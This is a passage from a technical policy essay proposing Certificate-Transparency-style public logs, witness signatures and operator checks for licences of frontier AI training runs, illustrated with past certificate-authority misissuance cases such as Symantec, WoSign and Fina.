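### Who would run the log

Choosing proofs over promises doesn't settle who keeps the log. An independent keeper could supply inclusion proofs just as well as an issuer could. There are three plausible arrangements:

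| Keeper | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each issuer | No valid licence can exist outside the issuer's own log | A captured issuer controls the log, so everything depends on the outside signatures |
| An international agency | Everyone reads a single list | An outage, or pressure on the agency, affects every country |
| Several states | Rival governments hold the records | An issuer can choose friendly keepers |

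An international agency looks like the tidiest choice to run the log, but somebody would have to create it, and it would have a dangerous amount of power. A log should accept every licence that an issuer grants, including improper ones, because its purpose is to expose them. If the agency's members disagreed about a particular training run, they might be tempted to refuse the entry. The dispute would then be about the agency's refusal, and the public record would not show that the issuer had granted the licence.

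Shared logs run by several states would resemble Certificate Transparency, in which an authority can use any log the browser accepts. Country A would naturally choose its allies' logs. Readers would also have to download the same licences from several places, a minor nuisance with so few entries.

The best arrangement is probably for each issuer to keep its own log while other countries run mirrors of it. The issuer can't grant a valid licence without making an entry, and can't later deny an entry that its signed tree head covers. Another advantage is that participants can be required to run the mirrors. DeBlasio explains that it has been hard for years to find enough organisations willing to run the web's transparency logs, because they get little in return, so Chrome will initially expect every certificate authority to run a mirror that the others can use. Countries could take on the same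 duty, at very little cost, when they joined a licensing agreement.

One outside signature would be too few for a licence, since Country A may have an ally that will sign anything. A stricter rule would require two. The first would come from the country where the data centre stands, which has an interest in knowing what happens there. In the example, Country B's regulator would receive the licence before the operator could accept it. The second would come from any one of several countries outside the issuer's alliance. If the rule named a single rival instead, that rival could block Country A's licences by refusing to sign. When the issuer and the data centre are in the same country, the first signature adds little, so the rule should require two from outside the alliance.

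### What an entry would contain

A web entry in the IETF draft is short. It has a format version, the issuer, the dates of validity, the website's name, a hash of its public key and room for extensions. A licence would need more, because a reader has to be able to judge whether the run should be happening. A workable entry for Company X might look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
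| Type | New licence | Separates new licences from amendments and withdrawals |
| Issuer | Country A's AI authority | Shows who is responsible |
| Developer | Company X and its registration number | Identifies the licence holder |
| Developer's key | Hash of Company X's public key | Stops anyone else from using the licence |
| Data centre | Operator and site in Country B | Ties the licence to one place |
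| Maximum computing | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Limits the size of the run |
| Permitted dates | 1 March to 29 April 2028 | Limits when the run can happen |
| Legal basis | Ordinary approval, or a named exemption | Lets readers check the grant against the rules |
| Safety case | Hash of the document | Fixes the text without publishing it |

Developers would object to publishing some of these details, but an issuer could replace certain fields with values that hide their contents. The entry should also state the licence's legal basis, even though web certificates have no equivalent field. A captured issuer would then have to name the rule it was relying on, and a false claim is easier to challenge than a missing one.

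The licence number doesn't need its own field because the entry's position in the log can serve as the number. The IETF draft similarly builds a certificate's serial number from the log's number and the entry's position. If Country A's log has 41 entries and readers can find only 40, they know which licence is missing. Operators can then refuse the licence with that number without seeing its contents.

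### From application to training run

Before it can check any licence, the operator in Country B needs the list of issuers' public keys, the keys of the countries that run mirrors, the rule on which signatures a licence must have, and the numbers of licences it must refuse. Country B's regulator could supply and update all of these.

Suppose Country A's log already holds 40 licences when Company X applies. An honest application would go as follows:

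1. **Application.** Company X sends the issuer its plans, its safety case and its public key.
2. **Decision.** The issuer reviews them and approves the run.
3. **Entry.** The issuer adds the licence to its log as entry 41.
4. **Tree head.** It computes the new root and signs a tree head for 41 entries.
5. **Outside signatures.** It sends the entry, the tree head and a consistency proof to the mirrors. Country B and Country C, which is outside Country A's alliance, each copy the entry, check that the first 40 are unchanged, and sign the tree head with the current time.
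6. **Licence file.** The issuer assembles the entry, its position, the inclusion proof, the tree head and the three signatures into one file, and sends it to Company X.
7. **Presentation.** After the 14 days of publication, Company X gives the file to the operator.

The inclusion proof is two hashes long, h33–40 and h1–32, because entry 41 is the last in the log. The signatures take up nearly all of the file. Even if each of the three parties signed with both ML-DSA and the bulkier hash-based scheme SLH-DSA, the file would be under 200 kilobytes.

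The time in step 5 would differ from web practice. The IETF draft sets the time to zero when a party signs for a certificate, since browsers don't need to check how long a certificate has been public. A cloud operator would need to check this for a licence, and it should use the mirrors' time because a captured issuer could backdate its own signature.

The operator then makes eight checks:

1. The file is complete and in the right format.
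2. The issuer is on the operator's list, and the licence number is not one that it must refuse.
3. The hash of the entry, combined with the two hashes in the proof, gives the root in the tree head.
4. The issuer's signature on the tree head is valid, and so are the two outside signatures that the rule requires.
5. Both outside signatures are at least 14 days old.
6. Company X can sign a random number chosen by the operator, using the private key that matches the hash in the entry. This shows that it hasn't merely copied the file from someone else.
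7. The site and dates match the order, and the chips cannot exceed the permitted amount of computing.
8. The operator has not already accepted this licence for another run.

The computing limit in check 7 is a matter of multiplication. If each of Company X's 50,000 chips can perform at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the most they could do in 60 days is:

50,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

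That is within the licensed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Real runs use only part of their chips' maximum speed, so the calculation overestimates the compute they use. Check 8 works because the licence names a single site. If it named several, the operators would have to tell one another when one of them accepted the licence.

If any check fails, the operator should refuse the run, keep the file and send a copy to its regulator. A file with the issuer's valid signature but no outside signatures may be an honest mistake, but it may also be the first evidence of a secret licence, and that evidence would be lost if the operator returned the file to Company X.

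If the captured issuer from the earlier example signs a licence but doesn't log it, there is no inclusion proof and check 3 fails. If it puts the licence in a private copy of the log, check 4 fails because honest mirrors won't sign a tree head that doesn't extend the one they signed before. The issuer must therefore publish the licence at least two weeks before the run, unless it can persuade two of the right countries to sign the private copy or find an operator that doesn't carry out the checks.

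Chrome will generally limit web certificates in the new system to 47 days and encourages seven. A mistake in a 60-day training licence could do harm for longer, so the operator should check for withdrawals and amendments every day while the run continues. An honest issuer would log a withdrawal as a new entry and leave the original in place. Country B's regulator should also be able to tell its operators to refuse a licence number, because a captured issuer wouldn't log the withdrawal.

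### If the log is unreachable

An operator can check a licence file without contacting the log, since the file contains the proof and the signatures and the operator already holds the keys. If Country A's server goes down after the mirrors have signed, Company X's licence still passes the first six checks. The operator needs a connection only to find out whether anyone has withdrawn or amended the licence, and it can check this with any up-to-date mirror.

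If an outage happens before the mirrors sign, there is no licence file yet, so the run has to wait, however urgent Company X says it is. An emergency exception would be an obvious way to issue a secret licence, and the IETF draft warns that an authority might feign an outage to avoid showing an entry. Requiring mirror signatures defeats this tactic, because a mirror that can't obtain the entry won't sign.

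If the operator can't reach any mirror either, it should not start new runs. Runs already under way could continue for a fixed period, perhaps 72 hours, after which the operator would pause them. Stopping them immediately would be excessive, and would give an attacker an easy way to disrupt every frontier developer by blocking a few servers. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so a pause would lose them time on the chips but little of the training already done. Clements reports that Chrome expects logs and mirrors in its test programme to be available 99% of the time, which allows no more than 7.2 hours of failure in a month. Several independent mirrors that met this standard would be very unlikely to fail together for three days by accident, so the regulator should treat such a failure as a possible attack.

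## What stops a log from hiding entries or showing different histories?

The cloud operator's checks catch a licence that is missing from the log, but they take for granted that everyone is looking at the same log. A dishonest keeper could run two versions. It could also promise to add an entry and then leave it out, or change an entry after people have read it. Outsiders can expose all of this, with a different check in each case:

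| What the keeper does | How to expose it | Who can do so |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a promise to add an entry | Ask for an inclusion proof after the deadline | Anyone who holds the promise |
| Rewrites history | Ask for a consistency proof | Anyone who saved an older tree head |
| Runs a split view | Compare tree heads | Any two parties who received different versions |

In an early draft of the revised rules for web logs, Laurie treats a keeper's failure to produce an inclusion proof as evidence that the log isn't working properly. This is weak evidence on its own, because the server may be down. Much stronger evidence would be the signed promise, a tree head signed after the deadline, and the complete list of entries. Anyone could hash the list, confirm that it matches the signed root, and see that the promised entry isn't there. A web log's list would contain many millions of certificates,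 but a licence log's few hundred entries would fit in an email. Operators who insist on inclusion proofs never rely on promises, so no one could use a broken promise to start a secret training run.

A consistency proof is only useful to someone who has an older tree head, so every regulator and operator should save each tree head it receives. A tree head takes less than 100 kilobytes, even with large post-quantum signatures.

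A log can also fail by accident. In 2025 a bug in the log software TesseraCT put incorrect data into a web certificate log at entries 4,357,956 and 4,552,365. IPng Networks, which ran the log, retired it on 8 September and opened a replacement, because it couldn't correct the two entries without changing the root.

To an outsider, a bug like this can look much like tampering. A licensing agreement should let an issuer report its own mistake, close the log and open another without an automatic penalty, because otherwise issuers will be tempted to hide their bugs. The faulty log should stay online, like any other closed log, so that nobody can fake a bug to hide an embarrassing licence.

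### Why sampling would miss a secret licence

Chrome has checked logging promises since March 2021, according to Ristić's *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (2022). The checks began with people who had chosen the stronger setting of Safe Browsing, Google's protection against dangerous websites. In June 2021, DeBlasio's *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (2021) proposed extending them to everyone who had not switched Safe Browsing off. This extension was in place by October 2023, when DeBlasio's *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (2023) confirmed that people who switch Safe Browsing off get no auditing.

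For most users, Chrome keeps the sampled promise private by sending Google only part of its hash, then looking for the full hash in the list Google returns. Thompson (2024) explains in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* that Chrome limits how many failed checks one browser can ever report, but not how many lookups it can make.

Because the result arrives after the connection has opened, all the browser could do for the user is show a warning. Andrew Ayer points out on his blog, agwa.name (2018), that a warning about a misbehaving log would confuse most people, so the browser has to report the problem to someone who understands it.

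The chance of catching a false certificate depends on how often the attacker uses it. If Chrome samples each connection with probability *p*, one use escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* uses escape with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of sampling at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose, for illustration, that Chrome samples one connection in 10,000:

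| Uses of the false certificate | Chance of sampling at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | About 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | Almost certain |

The last row is roughly the scale of the DigiNotar attack, which sampling at this rate would have detected about 30 times. An attacker who wanted to read the email of ten dissidents would be very unlikely to be caught. The formula also slightly overstates how well sampling works, because it assumes that the attacker can't block the report.

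Company X would use its secret licence only once. If operators checked one licence in ten, that licence would have a 90% chance of getting through, so they have to check every licence. This is little work, because there are only a few frontier runs a year.

Somebody also has to act on what the check finds. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis of the web's system, finds that Chrome-style auditing makes it possible to hold a dishonest log responsible but does not guarantee that certificates become public. It also describes a case where the audit never happens because a monitor receives the false certificate and ignores it. A regulator under political pressure could likewise ignore a suspicious licence file, so the operator should also send its copy to at least one body outside the country.

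### Gossip between browsers

Checking every licence against its own proof does not protect against a split view. The designers of Certificate Transparency expected gossip to address this. According to Educated Guesswork, they wrote that all users of a log should exchange tree heads, but left the method to a separate document.

*Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), an Internet Engineering Task Force draft, describes three ways for browsers to share the log data they have seen without revealing their users' browsing history.

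In SCT Feedback (an SCT is a log's promise to add a certificate), the browser stores the certificates and SCTs it receives from a website and sends them back on a later visit to the same site. Suppose an attacker poses as a bank for a week. The customer's browser keeps the false certificate and, once the attack ends and the customer reaches the real bank, sends it there. The bank knows it never requested that certificate and can pass the evidence to an auditor. Browsers may return certificates and SCTs only to the exact site name they came from, so the bank learns nothing about the customer's visits to other sites.

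In STH Pollination, browsers leave signed tree heads (STHs) on websites and collect ones that other browsers have left. Some of these tree heads eventually reach an auditor, who can ask the log for consistency proofs. A very rare tree head could identify the user whose browser carries it, so browsers pass on only recent ones and ignore logs that sign too often.

In the last method, a Trusted Auditor Relationship, the browser sends everything it sees to an auditor the user chooses. The auditor can check it thoroughly but also learns which sites the user visits. Chrome's sampling is similar but more cautious, with Google as the auditor.

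### What counts as proof of guilt

Three years before that draft, *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, by Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, showed how gossip could travel inside ordinary web traffic. In the simpler of its protocols, a browser sends a website the largest tree head it has, and the website replies with its own. If the two trees are the same size, their roots must match. If one is larger, both sides ask the log for a consistency proof and then keep only the larger tree head, since the larger tree contains everything in the smaller one.

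These requests for proofs burden the log, so the second protocol includes the proof in the gossip. Each message contains two tree heads and the hashes that connect them. Chuat and colleagues simulated a year of web traffic from 112 countries, with one browser in a thousand taking part. The simpler protocol added connections to the log equal to 8.58% of the participants' secure web connections. Including the proofs cut this to 0.0058%.

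Gossip also kept more browsers up to date. About 70% of those using the second protocol held a tree head from the last 24 hours, compared with fewer than 22% of browsers that remembered old promises and didn't gossip. Much of this benefit came from a few popular sites, and the results were almost as good when only google.com took part. The simulation measured how tree heads spread, but it did not include a dishonest log for the browsers to catch.

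If a keeper does run a split view, two tree heads can be enough to convict it. Suppose the operator in Country B and the regulator in Country D compare what Country A's log has given them:

| | Operator in Country B | Regulator in Country D |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Country A | Country A |
| Number of entries | 41 | 41 |
| Root | 9c4e… | 27b1… |
| Issuer's signature | Valid | Valid |

An honest log has only one root for its first 41 entries. Anyone with Country A's public key can check the signatures on both tree heads without trusting Country B or Country D, or knowing which licence caused the difference. The evidence can't show who used the key. Country A may say, perhaps truthfully, that a thief signed one of the tree heads, but operators have to stop accepting the key either way.

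A dishonest keeper could avoid equal sizes by adding a harmless licence to one version, so that the operator's tree has 41 entries and everyone else's has 42. Both parties would then ask for a consistency proof, and the keeper would send a bad one or fail to answer. Chuat and colleagues treat this as a warning rather than proof of cheating, because a network fault can also leave a request unanswered. Other users have to repeat the request and see whether they get the same result.

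A licence log can do better because it is small enough for a regulator to hold in full. The regulator in Country D has the list of all 42 licences, which hashes to the root that Country A signed. From the first 41, it can compute what the earlier root should have been. If that differs from the signed root the operator holds, the two tree heads and the list together prove that the log has two histories, without Country A's cooperation. A dishonest keeper can then avoid detection only by preventing the operator and the regulator from comparing tree heads.

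### Gossip through network equipment

Because browsers were slow to start gossiping, *Aggregation-Based Gossip for Certificate Transparency* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) proposed using network equipment to collect tree heads. Browsers would fetch the tree heads without encryption, and some routers and switches along the way would copy them. A separate computer would then request proof from the log that the copies were consistent, connecting through an anonymity network such as Tor so that the log's keeper couldn't tell which version to show it.

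The researchers measured the routes from about 3,500 networks over 20 days and estimated how many users this would protect. If the 32 most influential networks in an independent ranking took part, they would cover 31.6% of users fetching tree heads from Google's server and 58.1% of those fetching them from a server at NORDUnet, a Nordic research network. Google's figure is lower because Google has servers all over the world, so the data passes through fewer networks. The routes rarely changed during the study, so unprotected users would probably stay unprotected.

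An attacker who controls a user's whole connection can defeat this method, or any other that compares tree heads only after users have received them. The method also needs tree heads to travel unencrypted, but the internet was moving towards encrypting almost everything. Dahlberg and colleagues argued that tree heads are public anyway and that keeping them secret has no benefit. They were probably right, but it is hard to persuade people to make an exception to encryption.

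### Why browsers never adopted gossip

The Internet Engineering Task Force abandoned its draft, and as far as Rescorla knew in 2023, no browser had ever implemented gossip. He thinks the basic problem is that browsers have no natural way to find or communicate with one another. Websites could act as go-betweens, but their owners would have to be persuaded to install new software, which Chuat and colleagues expected to be much slower than updating browsers. The privacy rules complicate gossip further, and an attacker can try to push evidence out of a browser's storage by filling it with other material.

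Browser makers also had the easier option of sending tree heads to users themselves, since they already control the software and its list of trusted authorities. Users would have to trust the browser maker a little more, but they already trust it with nearly everything.

Rescorla doesn't think gossip is difficult for monitors, which read whole logs and have no browsing habits to hide. Apple has even got it working between iMessage users, in a related system for checking encryption keys, because people who message each other are already in contact.

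A few dozen states and cloud operators would be much more like monitors than browsers. A licensing agreement would list them all, so they wouldn't have to find each other. If 40 participants each published the latest tree head they had from each of 30 issuers once a day, there would be 1,200 tree heads a day, which one laptop could compare in seconds. A state also has much more reason than a website owner to run the comparison, since it might catch a rival cheating.

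Privacy is also a smaller problem. An operator that publishes the tree head from a licence file reveals roughly when the issuer granted the licence. But the public entry already has a date and names the data centre, unless the rules let the issuer hide that field.

Isolation is the one obstacle that partly remains. Cutting off the operator in Country B would be difficult, because it has several network connections and can telephone its own regulator. But if the data centre is in Country A, under the same government as the captured issuer, that government could give the operator a private version of the log and forbid it to show the tree head to anyone. The operator may obey even if it suspects what is going on.

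Gossip can also come too late. If the operators compare tree heads every Friday and the run begins on Monday, Company X gets four days of training before anyone notices. An operator could publish the tree head from the licence file and wait a day before allocating the chips, but an operator under orders from its government wouldn't do that. Valsorda's *Modern Transparency Logs* says that gossip doesn't work against the compromise of a whole system.

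Participants should still compare the tree heads they receive (known as gossip), because this takes almost no resources. Comparing them before a licence becomes valid is safer, and requires the licence file to contain other countries' signatures on the tree head.

### What a witness does

A witness signs a tree head only if it extends the last one that the witness signed for the same log. The mirrors described earlier are witnesses that also keep a copy of the entries. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification that several public witnesses use, sets out the steps:

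1. The keeper sends a new tree head, the size of the tree that the witness last signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the keeper's signature.
3. It checks that the old size matches its own record. If it doesn't, the witness refuses and tells the keeper the right size.
4. It checks the consistency proof. If the old and new trees are the same size, their roots must be identical.
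5. It saves the new tree head, and only then sends back its signature and the time.

In the last step, the witness has to check its record and update it as a single action. Otherwise, two requests arriving together could leave it with the smaller of two trees on record, and the keeper could then rewrite the entries missing from that tree without the witness detecting the change.

A witness needs little equipment because it stores only one tree head per log and checks a few hashes. It doesn't judge the entries, so if Country A logs a licence for a dangerous training run, every witness should still sign the tree head promptly.

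According to *tlog cosignature*, the specification for these signatures, a signature means that the signed root belongs to the largest consistent tree the witness had seen by the stated time. A single signature proves little about the log's past because it might be the witness's first, as Niels pointed out in a 2022 discussion on the mailing list of Sigsum, a free-software project for transparency logs. Two signatures from the same witness show that everything in the smaller tree is still in the larger one. A single signature does give a cloud operator a guarantee about the future, because an honest witness that has signed a tree containing Company X's licence will never sign one without it.

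If a keeper submits a tree head that is inconsistent with an earlier one, the web specification allows the witness to keep the request as possible evidence. For licences, witnesses should be required to keep it and should also publish it, so that a captured issuer exposes itself if it sends its private version of the log to an honest country.

Niels also suggested that a witness hide its identity until the keeper has committed to a tree head. A keeper running two versions of the log has to remember who has seen which, which is much harder if it doesn't know who is asking. State witnesses could do this easily by fetching the latest tree head through an ordinary internet connection before identifying themselves.

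### The public witness network in 2026

Witnesses for public logs exist, but most are still test services. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda describes adding witnesses to a small directory of encryption keys. He registered its log with the Witness Network, which keeps a shared list of logs for volunteers to watch. He then chose three witnesses and required signatures from any two. Collecting the signatures takes less than a second.

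One of the three belongs to TrustFabric, the Google team that develops much of the software for transparency logs. TrustFabric runs a development witness and a staging witness (a trial version of the real service), and its site, transparency.dev, describes the production witness as still in preparation. IPng Networks is also still building its production witness and has no launch date. It has tested its staging witness at up to 600 requests a second and with 50,000 logs, so capacity is not causing the delay. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the company's witness runs the latest development software and has a decent chance of encountering bugs. No one is paged if it fails at night.

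Witnesses' independence is a bigger problem than their reliability. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that 15 people around the world look after small dedicated devices called ArmoredWitnesses. TrustFabric operates the network, so the 15 devices count there as a single "reputational unit", meaning one organisation whose reputation is at stake. Sigsum's policy for real use includes three witnesses run by three companies, but all three companies have the same parent, which Rudberg (2026) acknowledges as a weakness in *Named policies for Sigsum*.

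A licensing agreement could reuse the software, which is free and well documented, but it shouldn't rely on these volunteers. It would need states to run their own witnesses, and to count those witnesses by who controls them. For example, witnesses run by four allied governments that take instructions from the strongest member should count as closer to one witness than to four.

### How many signatures are enough?

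According to a Sigsum presentation, the system's designers assume that an attacker controls the signer's key, the log and a few of the witnesses. This describes Country A well, since its captured issuer keeps its own log and has some loyal allies. The number of witness signatures required determines how many allies it needs.

Suppose there are *N* witnesses and a tree head needs *k* signatures. To run a split view, the keeper needs *k* signatures on each version, or 2*k* in total. If each witness signed only once, there would be at most *N* signatures, so at least 2*k* − *N* witnesses have to sign both versions, which honest witnesses don't do.

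Valsorda's directory has three witnesses and requires two signatures, so the formula gives 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, meaning that two versions can both be approved if just one witness signs both. One of the witnesses belongs to Geomys, which also runs the log. Geomys could get Google's signature on one version and Mullvad's on the other, and sign both itself. This hardly matters for a demonstration, but a licence log should never count the issuer's own country as an independent witness.

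Now suppose that *b* witnesses form a bloc that will sign whatever the keeper asks, or refuse to sign anything. Two conditions have to hold:

To prevent a split view: *b* < 2*k* − *N*, which means *k* > (*N* + *b*) / 2

To prevent a halt: *k* ≤ *N* − *b*, because the remaining witnesses must be able to supply all the signatures

A suitable *k* exists only if (*N* + *b*) / 2 is smaller than *N* − *b*. Doubling both sides gives *N* + *b* < 2*N* − 2*b*, which simplifies to:

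*N* > 3*b*

The bloc must therefore contain fewer than a third of the witnesses. With nine states acting as witnesses, the possible rules look like this:

| Signatures required | Witnesses who must sign both versions to split the log | Witnesses who must refuse in order to halt it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 |

If Country A has one loyal ally among the nine, requiring six or seven signatures prevents the two from splitting the log or halting it. Requiring only five would allow a split view, and requiring eight would let the pair halt the log by refusing to sign.

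With three allies, Country A leads a bloc of four of the nine witnesses, and any signature requirement lets the bloc either split the log into different histories or halt it. If the agreement requires five signatures, the bloc can split the log, and if it requires seven, the bloc can halt it. Six is the worst choice because the bloc can do either. To resist a bloc of four, the agreement would need more than three times as many witnesses as the bloc has members, so at least 13, with nine signatures required.

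Requiring signatures from seven of nine witnesses looks like the best rule for a small group of countries. Nobody knows in advance how large a bloc will be, and alliances change. If four witnesses collude, the rule still prevents a split view, and they can only stop new licences. Everyone would notice a stoppage at once and could see which countries had refused to sign, whereas a split view might stay secret until the model was finished.

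Under this rule, any three witnesses can block every new licence in the system, and some government will eventually use that power as leverage in an unrelated dispute. The agreement should oblige a witness to sign any tree head that passes the checks and to publish its reasons if it refuses. The other members could then replace a country that refuses without a good reason. Changing the list of witnesses would also need care, because a bloc that could replace honest witnesses with its allies could get the signatures it wanted without breaking the rules.

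The two-signature rule proposed earlier, which required one signature from the data centre's country and one from outside the issuer's alliance, does not prevent a split view. With nine witnesses, 2*k* − *N* is 2 × 2 − 9 = −5, so a split view needs no dishonest witness. Country A could show one version of its log to Country B and Country C and another to the remaining seven. Only Country B and Country C would then know about Company X's licence, unless someone else read one of their copies.

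The rule is still worth keeping because it ensures the licence reaches the country where the chips are. The operator should require signatures from Country B and Country C, and from at least seven of the nine witnesses. The two countries can count towards the seven if they are on the witness list.

### Operators and monitors need the same witnesses

Requiring seven signatures protects the operator from being shown a private version of the log only if the people checking the log for bad licences apply a similar rule. Suppose a journalist accepts any tree head with two signatures. Country A could get seven honest witnesses to sign a version containing Company X's licence, and the other two to sign a version without it. The operator and the journalist would each accept the version they were shown, and the journalist would not see the licence, even though no witness had signed both versions.

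The calculation is nearly the same as before. If the operator requires *k* signatures and the monitor requires *m*, at least *k* + *m* − *N* witnesses must have signed both versions. For an honest witness to be among them, this number has to be larger than the bloc:

*k* + *m* − *N* > *b*

In Valsorda's example with ten witnesses, if users require signatures from three, monitors need signatures from at least eight to guarantee that the two groups share a witness (3 + 8 − 10 = 1). This assumes that all ten are honest, and each dishonest witness adds one to the number that monitors need. If there were nine state witnesses, operators required seven signatures and a bloc of two witnesses were dishonest, monitors would need at least five. If the bloc might have four members, they would need seven. The simplest policy is for everyone to require seven.

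The seven witnesses also have to come from the same list. Niels described how a log can show users and monitors completely different trees, without anyone noticing, if the two groups trust entirely different witnesses. This could easily happen with licences. Western operators might trust nine Western governments while Chinese researchers trust nine others. Each group would be careful and consistent but unable to see what the other was shown. To prevent this, rival countries would have to agree on one list, which may be harder than any of the cryptography.

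Monitors need a convenient way to collect all the witnesses' signatures. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* leaves this unfinished, partly because many monitors could overload volunteer witnesses. Here there would be only nine state witnesses and a few new tree heads a day, so each country could post its latest signed tree head on a public web page, and monitors could read all nine.

A keeper can also hide entries without a split view by continuing to show monitors an old tree head. Suppose Country A's log has 41 entries, but a monitor still receives the tree head for 40, with a full set of valid signatures. The operator accepts licence 41 while the monitor sees nothing new. The older tree head is genuine, and Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp* (2021) points out that nobody could prove afterwards that the log or the witnesses had done anything wrong.

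To prevent this, monitors should check the time in the witnesses' signatures and reject a tree head that is too old. This check is easy to forget. Valsorda's own directory lacked it at first, and he added it later in about 15 lines of code. For a licence log, witnesses should sign every log's tree head at least once a day, even if nothing has changed, and monitors should require seven signatures from the last 24 hours. An honest witness that has signed a tree head with 41 entries will not later sign one with 40, so monitors will reject the old tree head within a day. With the 14-day waiting period, they would still have about 13 days to read Company X's licence and object before the training run could begin.

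## How well have public logs exposed bad certificate issuers?

A log can't expose an improper licence unless somebody reads the entries. In September 2014, Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, doubted that anyone would monitor the Certificate Transparency logs. After another member of a mailing list said that people would, he asked who would do it and why they would bother (Gutmann, 2014, *Gossip doesn't save Certificate Transparency*). He compared this expectation to the belief that open-source software is safer because lots of people will check the code.

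Chris Palmer (2014) replied the same day that a short script could search the logs for any names its owner cared about. He wrote that Google would certainly want to know the results, as would campaign groups, PayPal and Facebook, and that anyone already a target would write or share such a script.

Gutmann wasn't persuaded. Large companies already had pinning, under which Chrome, for example, accepted certificates for Google's sites only from a short list of authorities. He thought the logs wouldn't help small firms, such as an imaginary First Bank of Podunk, or help against fraudulent sites with names chosen to look like a real bank's. Laurie replied in October that a bank could at least see a lookalike site's certificate in the log and object to it, but that he couldn't tell what attack on the small bank Gutmann had in mind.

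Both sides were partly right. Google read the logs, but some other obvious targets of bad certificates didn't, and people with no connection to the affected websites did much of the useful monitoring.

### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a brand of the US security company Symantec, issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. It was for an "extended validation" certificate, which involves stricter checks on the website's owner. Chrome had required authorities to log such certificates since January, so the precertificate went into logs run by Google and DigiCert. Google found it there and announced the discovery on 18 September (Somogyi and Eijdenberg 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec had made the precertificate during an internal test. It was valid for only a day, and Google had no reason to think users were at risk.

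Pinning would probably not have detected this false certificate, because a pinning rule works only when a browser encounters the certificate, and there is no sign that any browser did. Gutmann thought Google already had the protection that the log provided.

Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates issued without the permission of the domains' owners. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google's staff then found several more after a few minutes' work in the logs. Symantec searched again and announced another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Mozilla's record of the case, *CA/Symantec Issues*, dates the practice from April 2009, so it had gone on for more than six years.

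Symantec did not yet have to log ordinary certificates, so most of these were found when it searched its own records a second time. It made that search only after outsiders showed that its first count was wrong. In response, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 onward.

In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who founded the monitoring company SSLMate, published a list of suspicious Symantec certificates. Symantec says he found them by analysing public logs. Ten were issued in the second half of 2016, after the new requirement took effect, and the most recent was five weeks old. All ten had been cancelled on the day of issue, but their entries remained in the logs. A training licence withdrawn on the day it was granted would likewise remain visible in a similar log.

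The certificates Ayer found in public data led investigators to CrossCert, a Korean company that Symantec allowed to approve certificates in its name. According to Mozilla, investigators eventually confirmed 127 improper certificates. CrossCert's staff had overridden warnings in Symantec's software, and Symantec had no procedure for reviewing the overrides. It relied instead on outside audits, which missed the problem, and it did not notice that CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its own audit to save money.

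The certificates did not show which of Symantec's partners had approved them. If a licensing authority delegates decisions, each log entry should name the body that made the decision, so that readers can see whether mistakes have a common source.

After Google lost confidence in Symantec, *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) announced that Chrome would reject Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and nearly all the rest from October 2018. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert. The October date was three years after the google.com precertificate, because so many websites needed time to replace their certificates. A licensing system would have far fewer documents to replace, but its members might find it harder to expel a government than to drop a company.

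### WoSign's backdated certificates

WoSign, then China's largest certificate authority, cheated deliberately, whereas Symantec was careless. Industry rules banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing hash function, from 1 January 2016. Browsers could enforce the ban by checking a certificate's start date, but the authority chooses that date. WoSign kept issuing SHA-1 certificates in 2016 and backdated them to December 2015.

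The first clues about WoSign came from a testing firm and GitHub's security team, not from routine reading of the logs. The SSL Store's *WoSign Mis-Issued SHA-1 SSL Certificates [Updated]* reports that Computest, a Dutch testing firm, discovered an interface that WoSign hadn't meant to make public, requested two SHA-1 certificates through it and got them. Then, on 17 August, GitHub's security team told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission, according to Google (2016). Böck explains that someone who controlled only a subdomain had been able to get a certificate for the larger domain.

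Google and Mozilla investigated in public with help from outside researchers. WoSign denied the backdating and admitted to 64 cases only after Mozilla produced forensic evidence, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), a trade body. The SSL Store's *Root Programs Still Deciding the Fate of WoSign* says that Mozilla's analysis used Certificate Transparency data. This data can expose a false date because a logging promise includes the time the log's keeper signed it. If a certificate dated December 2015 contains a promise from January 2016, the authority must have finished it in January or later. This didn't work for every certificate, because many had no promise inside them, according to the discussion that Gerv Markham (2016) of Mozilla opened.

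Investigators also used company records to show that WoSign had secretly bought StartCom, an Israeli certificate authority. Google concluded that WoSign had broken the rules deliberately. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* treats the backdating of certificates as the most serious failure. Mozilla, Apple and Google moved to stop trusting new certificates from both companies.

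Public logs seem to have been more useful as evidence against bad certificate issuers than as a way to detect them. A similar log would make it harder for a captured issuer to backdate a training licence, because the witnesses' signatures include their own timestamps.

### Fina's twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a small Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without authorisation from Cloudflare. Cloudflare runs a free service at that address, which millions of devices use to look up where websites are. An attacker who had one of these certificates and its private key, and could redirect users' traffic, might have posed as the service and sent users to false websites.

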